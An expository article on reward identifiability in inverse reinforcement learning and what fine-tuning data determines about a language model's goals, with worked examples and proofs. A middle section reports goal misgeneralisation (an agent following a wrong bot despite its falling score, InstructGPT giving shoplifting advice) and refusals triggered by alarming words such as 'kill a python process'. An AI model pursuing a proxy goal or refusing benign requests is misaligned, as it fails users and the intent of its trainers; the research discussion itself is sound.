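# Reward identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning, and whether a fine-tuning dataset determines a model's reward

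## Rewards, policies and the question of recovery

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring the goals of an agent, such as a person, an animal or a computer program, from its behavior. The goals are represented by a *reward function*, a rule that assigns a number to each situation and action. The working assumption is that the agent acts to maximize the total of those numbers over time. Reward identifiability is the study of which reward functions an observer could tell apart, from which observations, and under which assumptions about the agent.

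Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace the problem to the control theorist Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether someone watching an optimal controller could recover its cost function, and to economists who tried in the 1970s to infer utility functions from observations. Stuart Russell raised the problem for machine learning in 1998. It now comes up for language models too, because developers train them on examples of good answers and can ask what reward, if any, those examples determine.

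### Markov decision processes

Most of this work models an agent and its surroundings as a *Markov decision process*. This consists of a set of *states* the agent can be in, a set of *actions* the agent can take, and three other parts. The *dynamics*, written $T(s'|s,a)$, give the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. The reward function $R(s,a)$ scores each action in each state. The *discount factor* $\gamma$, usually below 1, reduces the weight of later rewards by multiplying a reward $t$ steps away by $\gamma^t$.

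The agent's behaviour is a *policy*, $\pi(a|s)$, meaning the probabilities with which it chooses each action in each state. The *value function* $V^\pi(s)$ is the discounted total reward the agent can expect if it starts in state $s$ and follows $\pi$. The *action value* is the same total for an agent that first takes some particular action $a$ and only then follows $\pi$:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s'|s,a)\, V^\pi(s')$$

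An optimal policy takes only actions with the highest achievable action value in each state.

Suppose a translator is either rested or tired each hour, and she either works or takes a break. Work leaves her tired and a break leaves her rested. Her reward for an hour's work is 6 when she is rested and 1 when she is tired, her reward for a break is 0, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is one half. Her best policy is to work when rested and take a break when tired. Starting rested, she receives rewards of 6, 0, 6, 0 and so on, so the value of being rested is 8 after discounting, and the value of being tired is 4. If she worked while tired, she would get 1 now plus half of 4 later, an action value of 3, whereas the action value of a break is 4. She therefore gives up an immediate reward in order to be rested the next hour, and an observer would be wrong to infer from her break that she gets no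 reward from working while tired.

### From reward to policy and back

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for a good policy. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) defines the inverse problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. *Learning from humans*, a 2018 explainer in The Gradient, uses driving to show why this is useful. To write a reward for driving by hand, an engineer would have to list everything a good driver cares about and weight each item, including how much more a pedestrian matters than a stop sign. With the inverse method, the engineer records people driving and infers the weights. However, one policy can be optimal for many different rewards, a problem Ng and Russell already knew about.

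To infer an agent's reward from its behaviour, an observer must assume something about how the reward produces the agent's policy. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this assumed link the *behavioural model*. The simplest model is perfect optimality, while others allow for noise. An *entropy-regularised agent*, for instance, maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness, so better actions are more likely but none has probability zero. Under that model, the translator would sometimes work while tired, and how often she did so would be evidence about her reward. Real people fit none of these models exactly, which is a separate source of error from the ambiguity of the reward itself.

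### Identification and estimation

Suppose an observer watches the translator for a week and cannot say what her reward is. The week may have been too short, which is a problem of estimation, or no amount of watching may be enough, which is a problem of identification. Statisticians have distinguished the two since the economist Tjalling Koopmans coined the word "identifiability" in 1949. *A general theory of identification* (2020) says that inference concerns how to learn from data, while identification concerns what we could learn from the data at all. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, describes identification problems as the difficulties that persist however large the sample grows, and thinks they are often bigger than the problems of estimation.

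Lewbel (2018), in *The Identification Zoo*, gives a definition of identification that applies directly here. Let $\phi$ be everything one could learn from unlimited data of the kind available, and let $\theta$ be the quantity of interest. Then $\theta$ is identified if $\phi$ and the model's assumptions together leave only one possible value for it. His history of the subject includes an example of what goes wrong when a quantity is not identified. In 1915 the economist Philip Wright recognised that what looked like an upward-sloping demand curve for pig iron was in fact a supply curve, traced out by shifts in demand. More years of prices and quantities would only have given a more precise estimate of the same misleading curve.

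In inverse reinforcement learning, $\theta$ is the reward and $\phi$ is usually the agent's policy together with the dynamics. Cao and colleagues show that estimating $\phi$ can be separated from identifying $\theta$. An observer estimates the policy by counting how often the agent picks each action in each state. If the agent keeps returning to every state, the observed frequencies converge to the true policy. The observer estimates the dynamics in the same way, by counting outcomes. More counting does not help determine which rewards could have produced exactly this policy under exactly these dynamics.

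More than one reward usually fits the data. For example, adding 10 to every entry of the translator's reward would not change what she does, so no amount of observation could rule that change out. A reward is *identifiable up to X* if unlimited data of the given kind would determine it except for changes of type X. The usefulness of such a result depends on how much those changes matter. An unknown constant is harmless for most purposes, but a reward that might be reversed in half the states is close to useless. These results also hold only for the given kind of data and the assumed model of behaviour. Lewbel insists that even a randomised experiment identifies nothing without a model.

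When several rewards fit an agent's behaviour equally well, one way to choose among them is to take the simplest. Manski objects to the general practice of preferring simpler hypotheses, which some philosophers and scientists defend, because he knows of no serious reason to think such hypotheses are more likely to be true. Whether or not he is right, a program that outputs a single reward function has chosen it from the candidates by some rule, and the result may depend more on that rule than on the agent's behaviour.

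### When the true reward matters

For some purposes the ambiguity does not matter. If the aim is to copy an agent in the environment where it was observed, any reward that leads to the right policy is enough, and one can also copy the policy directly without inferring a reward. Skalse and Abate distinguish this aim from that of understanding the agent's preferences. An inferred reward that helps a robot imitate a person need not match the person's real preferences, but it must if the aim is to understand the person.

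Copying what people have done is not enough to predict what they will do in a changed environment. Cao and colleagues argue this using the *Lucas critique*, named after the economist Robert Lucas. In 1976 Lucas argued against forecasting the effects of a new economic policy from patterns in past data. Those patterns reflect people's best responses to the old policy, and their best responses change when the policy does. A forecaster therefore needs to know what people want as well as what they have done.

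The translator example shows the same thing. Suppose builders start work next door and a break no longer leaves her rested. Under the reward given above, she should now keep working while tired, because an hour of work is worth 1 and an hour of stopping is worth 0. Now suppose a second translator is the same except that she dislikes working tired, so an hour of it is worth −1 to her. In the quiet house, the two behave identically. Once the builders arrive, the second works until she is tired and then does nothing for the rest of the day. An employer who knew only that both work when rested and stop when tired would predict that both would stop, and would be wrong about the first.

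### Fine-tuning a language model

Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, describe how a language model fits into the same framework. The state is the text so far, and an action is the next *token*, a word or a piece of one. The dynamics append that token to the text, so choosing "is" after "The color of the sky" always leads to "The color of the sky is". The model is a policy over next tokens, and the reward is the only part of the decision process that is unknown.

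Because appending a token works the same way everywhere, a "changed environment" for a model that writes a single answer mostly means new prompts. (Once the model talks to users or operates software, their responses become part of the dynamics, and the simplification fails.)

Fine-tuning further trains an existing model on a smaller, more deliberately chosen dataset. The existing model is called the *starting model* here, and often the "reference model" or "base model" in papers. Three kinds of data are common.

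- *Demonstrations.* People, or other models, write answers to prompts, and training raises the probability of those answers token by token. This is plain imitation and no reward appears anywhere in it. Its best-known weakness is that one slip can take the copier into states the demonstrator never reached, where it slips again, so that in the worst case mistakes grow with the square of the length of the sequence. That is a problem of estimation, and it shrinks as the copier's error rate falls.
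- *Comparisons.* Annotators see two answers and mark the better one. The usual method fits a reward function $r$ to their choices, assuming that they prefer answer $y$ to answer $y'$ with probability $1/(1+e^{-(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))})$, where $x$ is the prompt. It then trains the model to score well on $r$ without moving too far from the starting model. Direct preference optimisation, a popular alternative, trains on the comparisons without fitting a separate reward function.
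- *Scored answers.* A rule or an automatic grader gives each answer a number, for instance by checking the solution to a mathematics problem, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely.

Developers who train a model on scored answers already have the reward, but they may still need to recover the goal the model pursues after training, which can differ from that reward. In *goal misgeneralisation*, a model stays competent in a new situation but pursues something other than the reward it was trained on. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) concludes that optimising a model for a reward does not guarantee that the model will pursue that reward rather than a proxy for it.

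*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent in a simulated 3D world that earned reward for visiting coloured spheres in the right order. During training, it was often accompanied by an expert bot that knew the order. At test time, the researchers replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed this bot, skilfully avoiding every obstacle, even though it could observe its own score falling further and further below zero. Both "visit the spheres in the right order" and "follow the other bot" had fitted the agent's training, and the two goals led to different behaviour only after the bots were swapped.

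### Three things "the reward" can mean

So when somebody asks for the reward of a fine-tuned model, there are at least three things they might want.

- The *demonstrator's reward* is the one that the people or systems who produced the fine-tuning data were maximising. It is a fact about them, and would be the same if nobody had ever trained a model on their work.
- The *implicit reward* is the logarithm of the ratio between the fine-tuned model's probability for an answer and the starting model's probability for it, times a scaling constant. It is a fact about two models.
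- The *learned goal* is what the fine-tuned model's choices favour in situations where the candidate goals disagree. It is a fact about behaviour, mostly on prompts outside the dataset.

In the last of these, "goal" has a weak sense. Shah and colleagues count a model's behaviour as consistent with a goal in some setting if the model does well at the corresponding task there. The model need not represent the goal internally or desire to reach it. Several goals can be consistent with the same behaviour in training. An *ambiguous dataset* is one in which every example is consistent with two or more goals that call for different behaviour outside the dataset.

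Suppose a company pays annotators to respond to thousands of dangerous requests, and they politely refuse every one, always opening with an apology. Some may care about preventing harm, while others may care about passing the company's quality check, which requires an apology. These demonstrators have different rewards but produce the same text on these prompts.

The implicit reward depends on the starting model, which the annotators never saw. Suppose the fine-tuned model gives a stock refusal to some prompt with probability 0.99. If the starting model already gave it with probability 0.9, the log ratio of the two probabilities is about 0.1. If the starting model gave it with probability 0.01, the log ratio is about 4.6. The annotators, their data and the final behaviour on that prompt are the same in both cases.

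Finding out which goal a model has learned requires testing it on other prompts. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses the question "How to kill a python process", which is about stopping a computer program but contains an alarming verb. A model whose refusals track harmful intent should answer it, while one whose refusals track alarming words should refuse. The refusal data need not separate the two, because a harmful prompt contains both harmful intent and particular wording, and training can tie the stock refusal to either, as *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) describes. There is some evidence that wording plays a part. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) took harmful training prompts and deleted the openly harmful words, leaving innocuous fragments. In the models' internal activations, the harmless questions that the models wrongly refused lay closer to these fragments than did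 the harmless questions they answered.

That is a correlation, and a model that tracks intent might also refuse the Python question through misreading it. Shah and colleagues would call the refusal goal misgeneralisation only if the model were capable of getting such questions right.

Shah and colleagues also give a contrasting case, in which InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model fine-tuned on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on how to steal from a grocery store. Perhaps it had seen few harmful questions in training, so that "give an informative answer" fitted the data as well as the intended goal did, and the model learned a goal that differed from the demonstrator's reward. But OpenAI had also told its annotators to put helpfulness first, so they might have preferred the shoplifting advice, in which case the model did what they were rewarding. One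 of InstructGPT's creators guessed that the annotators had disagreed with each other on such questions. Shah and colleagues leave the case open, and the transcript alone is not enough to settle it.

Asking whether a fine-tuning dataset determines the reward therefore means asking three questions. Would unlimited data from the same annotators, on the same kinds of prompt, determine what they were maximising, and up to what changes? Does the dataset alone determine the implicit reward, or are the two models needed as well? And does the dataset determine what the model will do on prompts where the goals that fit the data lead to different responses?

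## Ng and Russell's result that one policy fits many rewards

In *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, Kalman (1964) asked which performance measures make a given control rule optimal, and gave a complete answer for linear systems with quadratic costs and a single control variable. In 2000, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* answered the same question for Markov decision processes by showing that a given policy is optimal for exactly those reward functions that satisfy a set of linear inequalities. Infinitely many reward functions satisfy them.

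### The condition

The result is simplest for a reward that depends only on the state. Assume that the observer knows the dynamics and the agent's whole policy, so that estimation plays no part. Relabel the actions so that the one the agent takes in each state is always $a_1$. Then let

- $R$ be the list of rewards, one for each state;
- $P_a$ be the table of dynamics for action $a$, in which the row for state $s$ holds the probabilities of the next state;
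- $V$ be the list of values of the states under the agent's policy;
- $I$ be the identity matrix, and $\gamma$ the discount factor as before.

The value of a state is its reward plus the discounted value of wherever $a_1$ leads, so $V = R + \gamma P_{a_1} V$. Solving for $V$ gives

$$V = (I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R$$

The inverse exists because $\gamma$ is below 1. It equals $I + \gamma P_{a_1} + \gamma^2 P_{a_1}^2 + \dots$, so its entries are the discounted numbers of visits the agent will make to each state.

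A policy is optimal exactly when no single change of action in any state would improve on it. The action value of $a$ is the state's reward plus $\gamma$ times the matching entry of $P_a V$. Since the state's reward is the same whichever action the agent takes, it drops out of the comparison, and the requirement becomes $P_{a_1} V \ge P_a V$ in every state. Substituting for $V$ gives Ng and Russell's condition, which must hold for every other action $a$:

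$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \ge 0$$

Everything to the left of $R$ comes from the dynamics and the policy, so the observer can compute it. Because the inequalities are linear in $R$, the average of two rewards that fit also fits.

Now take a world with two states, A and B. Action $a_1$ always leads to B, action $a_2$ always leads to A, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. The agent always goes to B. From B it collects $R(B)$ for ever, so $V(B) = 10R(B)$. From A it collects $R(A)$ once and then goes to B, so $V(A) = R(A) + 9R(B)$. Going to B is at least as good as going to A when $V(B) \ge V(A)$, which simplifies to

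$$R(B) \ge R(A)$$

If we write each reward as a pair $(R(A), R(B))$, then (0, 0), (0, 1), (0, 100) and (−5, −4) all fit the agent's behaviour. The behaviour rules out half of all possible pairs but does not determine which of the rest is right.

### Constants and units

Three of those four pairs differ only in their units, so nothing is lost by ignoring the differences between them. Multiplying (0, 1) by 100 gives (0, 100), and subtracting 5 from both entries gives (−5, −4). Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare this to counting money in dollars or cents. They suggest subtracting the lowest reward from every entry and dividing by the range, which turns all three pairs into (0, 1). They also prove that two state-only rewards lead to the same optimal policies in every environment exactly when this procedure makes them equal.

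An agent with the reward pair (0, 0) has no preferences, so every policy is optimal for it, including always going to B. The same holds for any constant reward in any environment, so a constant reward always passes Ng and Russell's test. Amin and Singh point out that no algorithm can reliably identify a constant reward. An indifferent agent may happen to behave exactly like one that wants to be at B, and an algorithm guaranteed to recognise the indifferent agent would get the other one wrong. They therefore require an algorithm to succeed only when the true reward is not constant. This assumes that the agent has some preference, which is usually easy to accept.

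### Potential shaping

When a reward can depend on transitions as well as states, many more changes to it leave behaviour the same. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied *reward shaping*, which means adding bonuses to a reward to help an agent learn faster. Poorly chosen bonuses can change what the agent should do. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes a 1998 experiment in which two researchers trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

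The remedy is to charge for the way back. Give each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its *potential*, and for each move from $s$ to $s'$ add the bonus

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The bonuses then cancel along any path. The first move adds $\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ and the second, after discounting, takes $\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ away again. The second also adds $\gamma^2\Phi(s_2)$, which the third takes away, and so on:

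$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\left(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right) = -\Phi(s_0)$$

Only the potential of the starting state remains in the total. The agent cannot affect where it starts, so every policy's total shifts by the same amount and the ranking of policies does not change. Adding a constant to the reward is a special case. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a potential of −10 in every state adds 1 to the reward for every move.

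Potential shaping can change the apparent meaning of a reward much more than a change of units does. In the two-state world, take the reward (0, 1), which gives the agent 1 for each step it spends at B, and set $\Phi(A) = 0$ and $\Phi(B) = 10$. The shaped reward is 9 for going from A to B, −9 for leaving B, and 0 for staying in either state. Someone reading the original reward would conclude that the agent likes being at B, but from the shaped reward they would conclude that it likes arriving at B, dislikes leaving, and gets nothing from being there. Both rewards make the same policy optimal, so observing an optimal agent in this world could not provide evidence for one description over the other.

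Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Any change to the reward other than potential shaping and multiplication by a positive number could change the optimal policy in some environment. An observer who has seen only one environment must allow for more changes than these two, because a change can preserve the optimal policy there and alter it elsewhere.

### The actions nobody takes

We can add a third state, C, to the two-state world, with an action that always leads there. If the agent still always goes to B, the same calculation shows that its policy is optimal when $R(B)$ is at least as large as both $R(A)$ and $R(C)$. So the rewards (0, 1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1, 0) for states A, B and C both fit, and no change of units turns one into the other. If B becomes unreachable, an agent with the first reward goes to C and an agent with the second goes to A.

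This is the most troublesome kind of ambiguity, because it concerns real preferences. It is also what separated the two translators, who both stopped work when tired but for whom working tired was worth 1 and −1. Amin and Singh give a spatial version, in which an agent on a grid takes a shortest path to a square $x$ from wherever it starts. Perhaps only $x$ is rewarding. Perhaps another square, $y$, carries a smaller reward, and the agent passes through it whenever one of the shortest paths to $x$ allows. The arrows showing its policy are the same in both cases. (Moving the walls of the grid can tell the two apart, which is why observing an agent in several environments helps.)

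### Ng and Russell's way of choosing one reward

A program that must output a single reward needs some way to choose among those that fit, and it had better not return the constant one. Ng and Russell proposed what they called natural heuristics. Their program looks for the reward that most clearly separates the agent's action from the runner-up. In each state it measures the gap between the action value of $a_1$ and that of the second-best action, and it adds up the gaps. It then subtracts a penalty for large rewards. In Amin and Singh's notation, where $P_a(s)$ is the row of $P_a$ for state $s$, the quantity to maximise is

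$$\sum_{s} \min_{a \neq a_1}\left[(P_{a_1}(s) - P_a(s))(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R\right] - \lambda\sum_s |R(s)|$$

The search covers only rewards that satisfy the optimality condition and stay within a fixed maximum size. Without the size limit, doubling a reward would double every gap, so there would be no best answer. The penalty, whose strength is $\lambda$, favours rewards that are zero in most states. *Linear programming*, a standard method for maximising a linear quantity subject to linear inequalities, solves the problem quickly.

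In the three-state world, suppose that rewards must lie between −1 and 1. The program returns (−1, 1, −1) with $\lambda = 1$ and (0, 1, 0) with $\lambda = 2$. With $\lambda = 4$, the penalty outweighs the gaps and it returns (0, 0, 0), the degenerate answer that the rule was supposed to avoid. The program gives A and C the same reward at all three settings. The output is the same for an agent that likes C nearly as much as B and an agent that detests C, because the policy is the only part of the formula that depends on the agent.

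The size of the gap is an assumption, because an optimal agent goes to B just as reliably when it would lose almost nothing by going elsewhere. A large gap is chosen because it seems to explain the behaviour most strongly, since an agent that would lose a lot by going elsewhere has a good reason to go to B. The penalty is a preference for simplicity, and Manski's objection to such preferences applies to it directly. The Gradient notes that Ng and Russell allowed that other heuristics might be useful. Later algorithms used other heuristics.

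Amin and Singh measured how far off the rule can be. They gave a simulated agent a ten-by-ten grid in which one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing, and tried to recover these values from the agent's full policy in a single maze. Over 100 random mazes and ten settings of $\lambda$, even the best combination had an error above 5 on its worst square. This figure makes the method look better than it is, because they chose the best combination by comparing its output with the true reward, which an ordinary user could not do. The error was this large even though the penalty favours sparse rewards and only six of the hundred squares had any reward.

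### Reporting every reward that fits

The alternative is to return to Kalman's version of the question and report the *feasible reward set*, which contains every reward under which the observed policy is optimal. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, say that this approach avoids the ambiguity by postponing the choice of a reward. The policy and the dynamics determine the set completely, so it is identified, and an observer with enough data can estimate it as closely as desired.

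Ng and Russell described the set by a test that each candidate must pass. As *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) recounts, work published in 2021 gave a formula that generates its members instead. For rewards that depend on states and actions, with discounting, the formula is

$$R(s,a) = V(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'} T(s'|s,a)V(s') - A(s,a)$$

$V$ can be any list of numbers, one for each state. The penalty $A(s,a)$ is zero for actions the agent takes and can be any non-negative number for actions it never takes. The two terms with $V$ are potential shaping, with $-V$ as the potential. So every reward that fits is the all-zero reward after shaping, minus penalties on the actions the agent never takes.

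The formula gives the first translator's reward when the value is 8 for being rested and 4 for being tired, and the penalty is 4 for taking a break when rested and 1 for working when tired. Raising that last penalty from 1 to 3 gives the second translator's reward. The reward table has four entries, and the observer can choose four numbers in the formula, two values and two penalties. An observer who knows the full policy can therefore conclude only that neither penalty is negative, which doesn't determine any entry in the table.

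Metelli and colleagues also point out that the formula depends on whether the agent ever takes an action and not on how often. An optimal agent that takes two actions in the same state must rate them equally, whether it splits them evenly or takes one of them 99 times in 100. (Frequencies are informative about an agent that makes noisy choices, which needs a different behavioural model.)

Requiring the reward to depend only on the state, as Ng and Russell's condition does, would shrink the set of feasible rewards, but it can make the inferred reward sensitive to small errors in the estimated dynamics. In an example from Metelli and colleagues, the agent's chosen action leads to a good state slightly more often than to a bad one. If the observer estimates the probability of reaching the good state as just below one half instead of just above it, the agent seems to prefer the bad state. More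 data will eventually correct the error, but no fixed level of precision in the dynamics is enough for every case. When the reward can depend on actions as well as states, a small error in the dynamics changes the feasible set only slightly.

In *Reward Compatibility*, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025) show that without further assumptions, no method can learn the feasible set efficiently when there are very many states, which rules out most driving or helicopter problems. They also object that a reward is either in the set or out of it, however close it comes to fitting. In the two-state world, the rewards (1, 0.99) and (1, 0) are both outside the set for an agent that always goes to B. But starting from A, that agent falls short of the best possible total of 10 by only 0.09 under the first reward and by 9 under the second. Lazzati and colleagues propose grading each reward by this shortfall,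 and give an algorithm that can do so in some large problems where learning the whole set is infeasible.

Anyone who wants to train a robot with the result still has to pick one reward. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) proposes the centroid, an average over the feasible set. That seems more defensible than an extreme point, but the average depends on how one weights the candidates beforehand, and the agent's behaviour does not determine those weights.

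### Demonstrators who make mistakes

The results so far assume that the demonstrator behaves optimally. If the observer allows for mistakes, the feasible set for one demonstrator grows to include rewards under which the behaviour is only close to optimal. Several demonstrators can shrink this set. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) found that adding imperfect demonstrators to a perfect one can narrow it considerably.

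Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, do not assume that any demonstrator is optimal. For each demonstrator $k$, the observer specifies $\epsilon^k$, the most by which that person's total reward could fall short of the best possible. Each bound gives one linear inequality, and the method keeps the set of rewards that satisfy them all. Adding a demonstrator can only remove rewards from this set, and the true reward always stays in it if the bounds are correct.

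Kim and colleagues prove that this set comes close to the one a perfect demonstrator would have given if some mixture of the demonstrators behaves nearly optimally and the declared shortfalls are small. They also prove that it can come close even when all the demonstrators are poor, provided that they are good at different things. In one test, the agent must cross a grid with 20 shortcuts, and each demonstrator knows only one of them. A reward that heavily punished using the seventh shortcut would make the demonstrator who uses it look worse than declared, so the method discards that reward even though none of the others use that shortcut.

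The score for each recovered reward is how far the truly optimal policy falls short under it, so lower is better. The score was 0.389 with one demonstrator and 0.043 with all 20. A standard method based on noisy optimality improved only from 0.564 to 0.550. That method fits one reward to the pooled data, in which nearly everyone ignores any given shortcut. A second test used a small language model and five arithmetic tools, with each demonstrator competent at one tool. With all five demonstrators, the recovered reward ranked a correct answer above a slightly wrong one 75% of the time, while the standard method averaged 32%, below the 50% a constant reward would get.

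These are good results for data that contains no expert, but they do not reduce the ambiguity below what Ng and Russell found. The method aims to recover the feasible set of a perfect demonstrator, and that set still contains the constant reward, which would get a perfect score of 0 on the grid test. Kim and colleagues therefore also need a rule for selecting a reward. They choose the one under which the demonstrators most outperform a baseline policy assumed to be much worse, and for a language model they suggest using the pretrained model as the baseline. The method also relies on the declared shortfalls. When nobody knows these, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with generous values and tightening them while watching how well the learned reward performs.

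## What an agent's randomness reveals about its reward

An agent that always takes its best action doesn't reveal how much worse the alternatives are, which is why the two translators looked identical. If the translators were less likely to make mistakes that lost them more reward, the frequency of each mistake would be evidence of how much reward it lost them.

### How an entropy-regularised agent chooses

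An entropy-regularised agent makes mistakes in this way. It maximises the expected value of

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\left(R(s_t,a_t) - \lambda\log\pi(a_t|s_t)\right)$$

The second term is the bonus for randomness, which is larger for actions the agent rarely takes. The number $\lambda$ sets the size of the bonus and is unrelated to the penalty $\lambda$ in Ng and Russell's program.

In each state, the agent chooses probabilities that maximise the average of $Q(s,a) - \lambda\log\pi(a|s)$ over its actions, where $Q$ now includes future bonuses as well as future rewards. At the best mixture, the agent can gain nothing by moving a little probability from one action to another. This requires $Q(s,a) - \lambda\log\pi(a|s)$ to be the same for every action. Since the average of equal amounts is that same amount, it must be the value of the state, $V(s)$. Rearranging gives the *softmax* policy:

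$$\pi(a|s) = \exp\left(\frac{Q(s,a) - V(s)}{\lambda}\right), \qquad V(s) = \lambda\log\sum_{a}\exp\left(\frac{Q(s,a)}{\lambda}\right)$$

The second equation follows from the first because the probabilities add up to 1. As $\lambda$ grows, the probabilities become more even, and as $\lambda$ shrinks towards zero, the agent approaches a perfect optimiser.

For any two actions, the softmax implies

$$\lambda\log\frac{\pi(a_1|s)}{\pi(a_2|s)} = Q(s,a_1) - Q(s,a_2)$$

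An observer who knows $\lambda$ can therefore calculate the difference between two action values from how often the agent takes each action. With $\lambda = 1$, the first translator would work in 29% of her tired hours and the second in 5%, so an observer who saw enough of those hours could tell them apart.

An agent's randomness reveals its reward only if it depends on the stakes. If an agent acted optimally nine times out of ten and otherwise picked an action uniformly at random, its mistakes would reveal nothing about its reward. Even when the randomness does depend on the stakes, a large gap in reward is identified but would take an enormous amount of data to estimate. With $\lambda = 1$, an agent takes an action that is 10 points worse than the best about once for every 22,000 times it takes the best one.

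### The rewards that fit a noisy policy

Action values combine immediate reward with everything that comes later, and knowing the gaps between them does not separate the two. Cao and colleagues work out exactly how much ambiguity this leaves. Writing out $Q$ in the softmax and solving for the reward gives

$$R(s,a) = \lambda\log\pi(a|s) + v(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'|s,a)\,v(s')$$

where $v$ is the agent's value function. Their first theorem is that $v$ can be any list of numbers at all, one for each state. Whichever list the observer picks, the formula gives exactly one reward under which the observed policy is optimal for an entropy-regularised agent and $v$ is its value function.

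The proof starts from an arbitrary $v$ and the reward that the formula gives for it. The value function for this reward has to satisfy

$$V(s) = \lambda\log\sum_a\exp\left(\frac{R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'|s,a)V(s')}{\lambda}\right)$$

If we put $v$ in place of $V$ on the right, the terms for the next state cancel and leave $v(s) + \lambda\log\sum_a\pi(a|s)$, which is just $v(s)$. So $v$ is a solution, and what remains is to show that there is no other. Let $g(s)$ be the difference between the true value function and $v$, divided by $\lambda$. The same substitution gives

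$$e^{g(s)} = \sum_a\pi(a|s)\exp\left(\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'|s,a)\,g(s')\right)$$

At the state where $g$ is largest, the right-hand side is an average of terms that are each at most $\exp(\gamma\max g)$, so $\max g$ is at most $\gamma\max g$. Since $\gamma$ is below 1, $\max g$ cannot be positive. By the same argument at the state where $g$ is smallest, $\min g$ cannot be negative. Therefore $g$ is zero everywhere and $v$ is the true value function.

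Counting gives the same answer more quickly. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, the reward has $nk$ entries. The policy has $k-1$ independent probabilities in each state, because the $k$ probabilities sum to one. That leaves $nk - n(k-1) = n$ degrees of freedom in the reward, one for each state.

The formula is close to the one for a perfect optimiser, where the observer could choose both the values and a non-negative penalty for each action the agent never took. Here $-\lambda\log\pi(a|s)$, which the observer can measure, replaces the penalty. For the translator, whose reward has four entries, this cuts the free numbers from four to two. The reward can still vary, but only by potential shaping with $-v$ as the potential.

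### Immediate reward or a better future

Suppose that an agent in some state has two actions. Action 1 leads to state X and action 2 leads to state Y. It takes action 1 with probability 0.8 and action 2 with probability 0.2, and the observer knows that $\lambda = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$. The log odds are $\log(0.8/0.2) = 1.386$, so

$$1.386 = R(1) - R(2) + 0.9\,(v(X) - v(Y))$$

X and Y may be equally valuable, with action 1 giving 1.386 more immediate reward than action 2. Or both actions may give the same immediate reward, with X worth 1.54 more than Y, since 0.9 times 1.54 is 1.386. If X were worth 3 more than Y, action 1 would have to give 1.314 less immediate reward than action 2, and the agent would accept the lower immediate reward to reach X.

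Watching the agent in X and Y doesn't settle the matter, because its behaviour in X is no evidence of how good it is to be in X. The observer can raise $v(X)$ by adding the same amount to the reward for every action available in X, with a correction for any action that might lead back there. This doesn't change which actions the agent prefers in X.

Cao and colleagues demonstrated the problem on a random environment with 10 states and 5 actions. They gave a program the exact dynamics and policy, and had it search from six random starting points for a reward and a value function that would reproduce the policy. Its reward reproduced the action probabilities to within a few ten-thousandths but was still wrong. This is expected because the reward has 50 entries and the policy supplies only 40 independent numbers.

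The easiest choice is to set $v$ to zero everywhere, which makes the reward $\lambda\log\pi(a|s)$. This is sometimes called the *myopic* reward, because it explains every choice by immediate reward alone. For the first translator, it gives −1.23 for working while tired and −0.34 for taking a break while tired. Someone who took these numbers as her true reward would wrongly conclude that, later effects aside, she likes taking a break better than working while tired.

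### Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning

The best-known algorithms for noisy demonstrators come from *maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning*, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008. Entropy is a measure of randomness. The idea is to find the most random behaviour that still matches chosen statistics of the demonstrations, so as to assume as little as possible beyond them. In the resulting model, the probability of a whole trajectory $\tau$ of states and actions is proportional to

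$$\rho(s_0)\prod_t T(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t)\,e^{R(s_t,a_t)}$$

where $\rho$ gives the probability of each starting state. When actions have certain outcomes, an entropy-regularised agent with $\lambda = 1$ and no discounting also produces trajectories with these probabilities. When outcomes are random, the two differ, because the formula makes lucky outcomes more likely as well as good choices. Ziebart's 2010 version, *maximum causal entropy*, applies the randomness only to the agent's choices and leads to the softmax policy above.

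Cao and colleagues argue that many methods in this family tacitly treat the demonstrator as myopic. They compare the trajectory formula with the softmax and find that using the formula amounts to assuming a constant value function. Demonstrations can never contradict this assumption, since any $v$ fits them, so their consistency with it is no reason to believe it.

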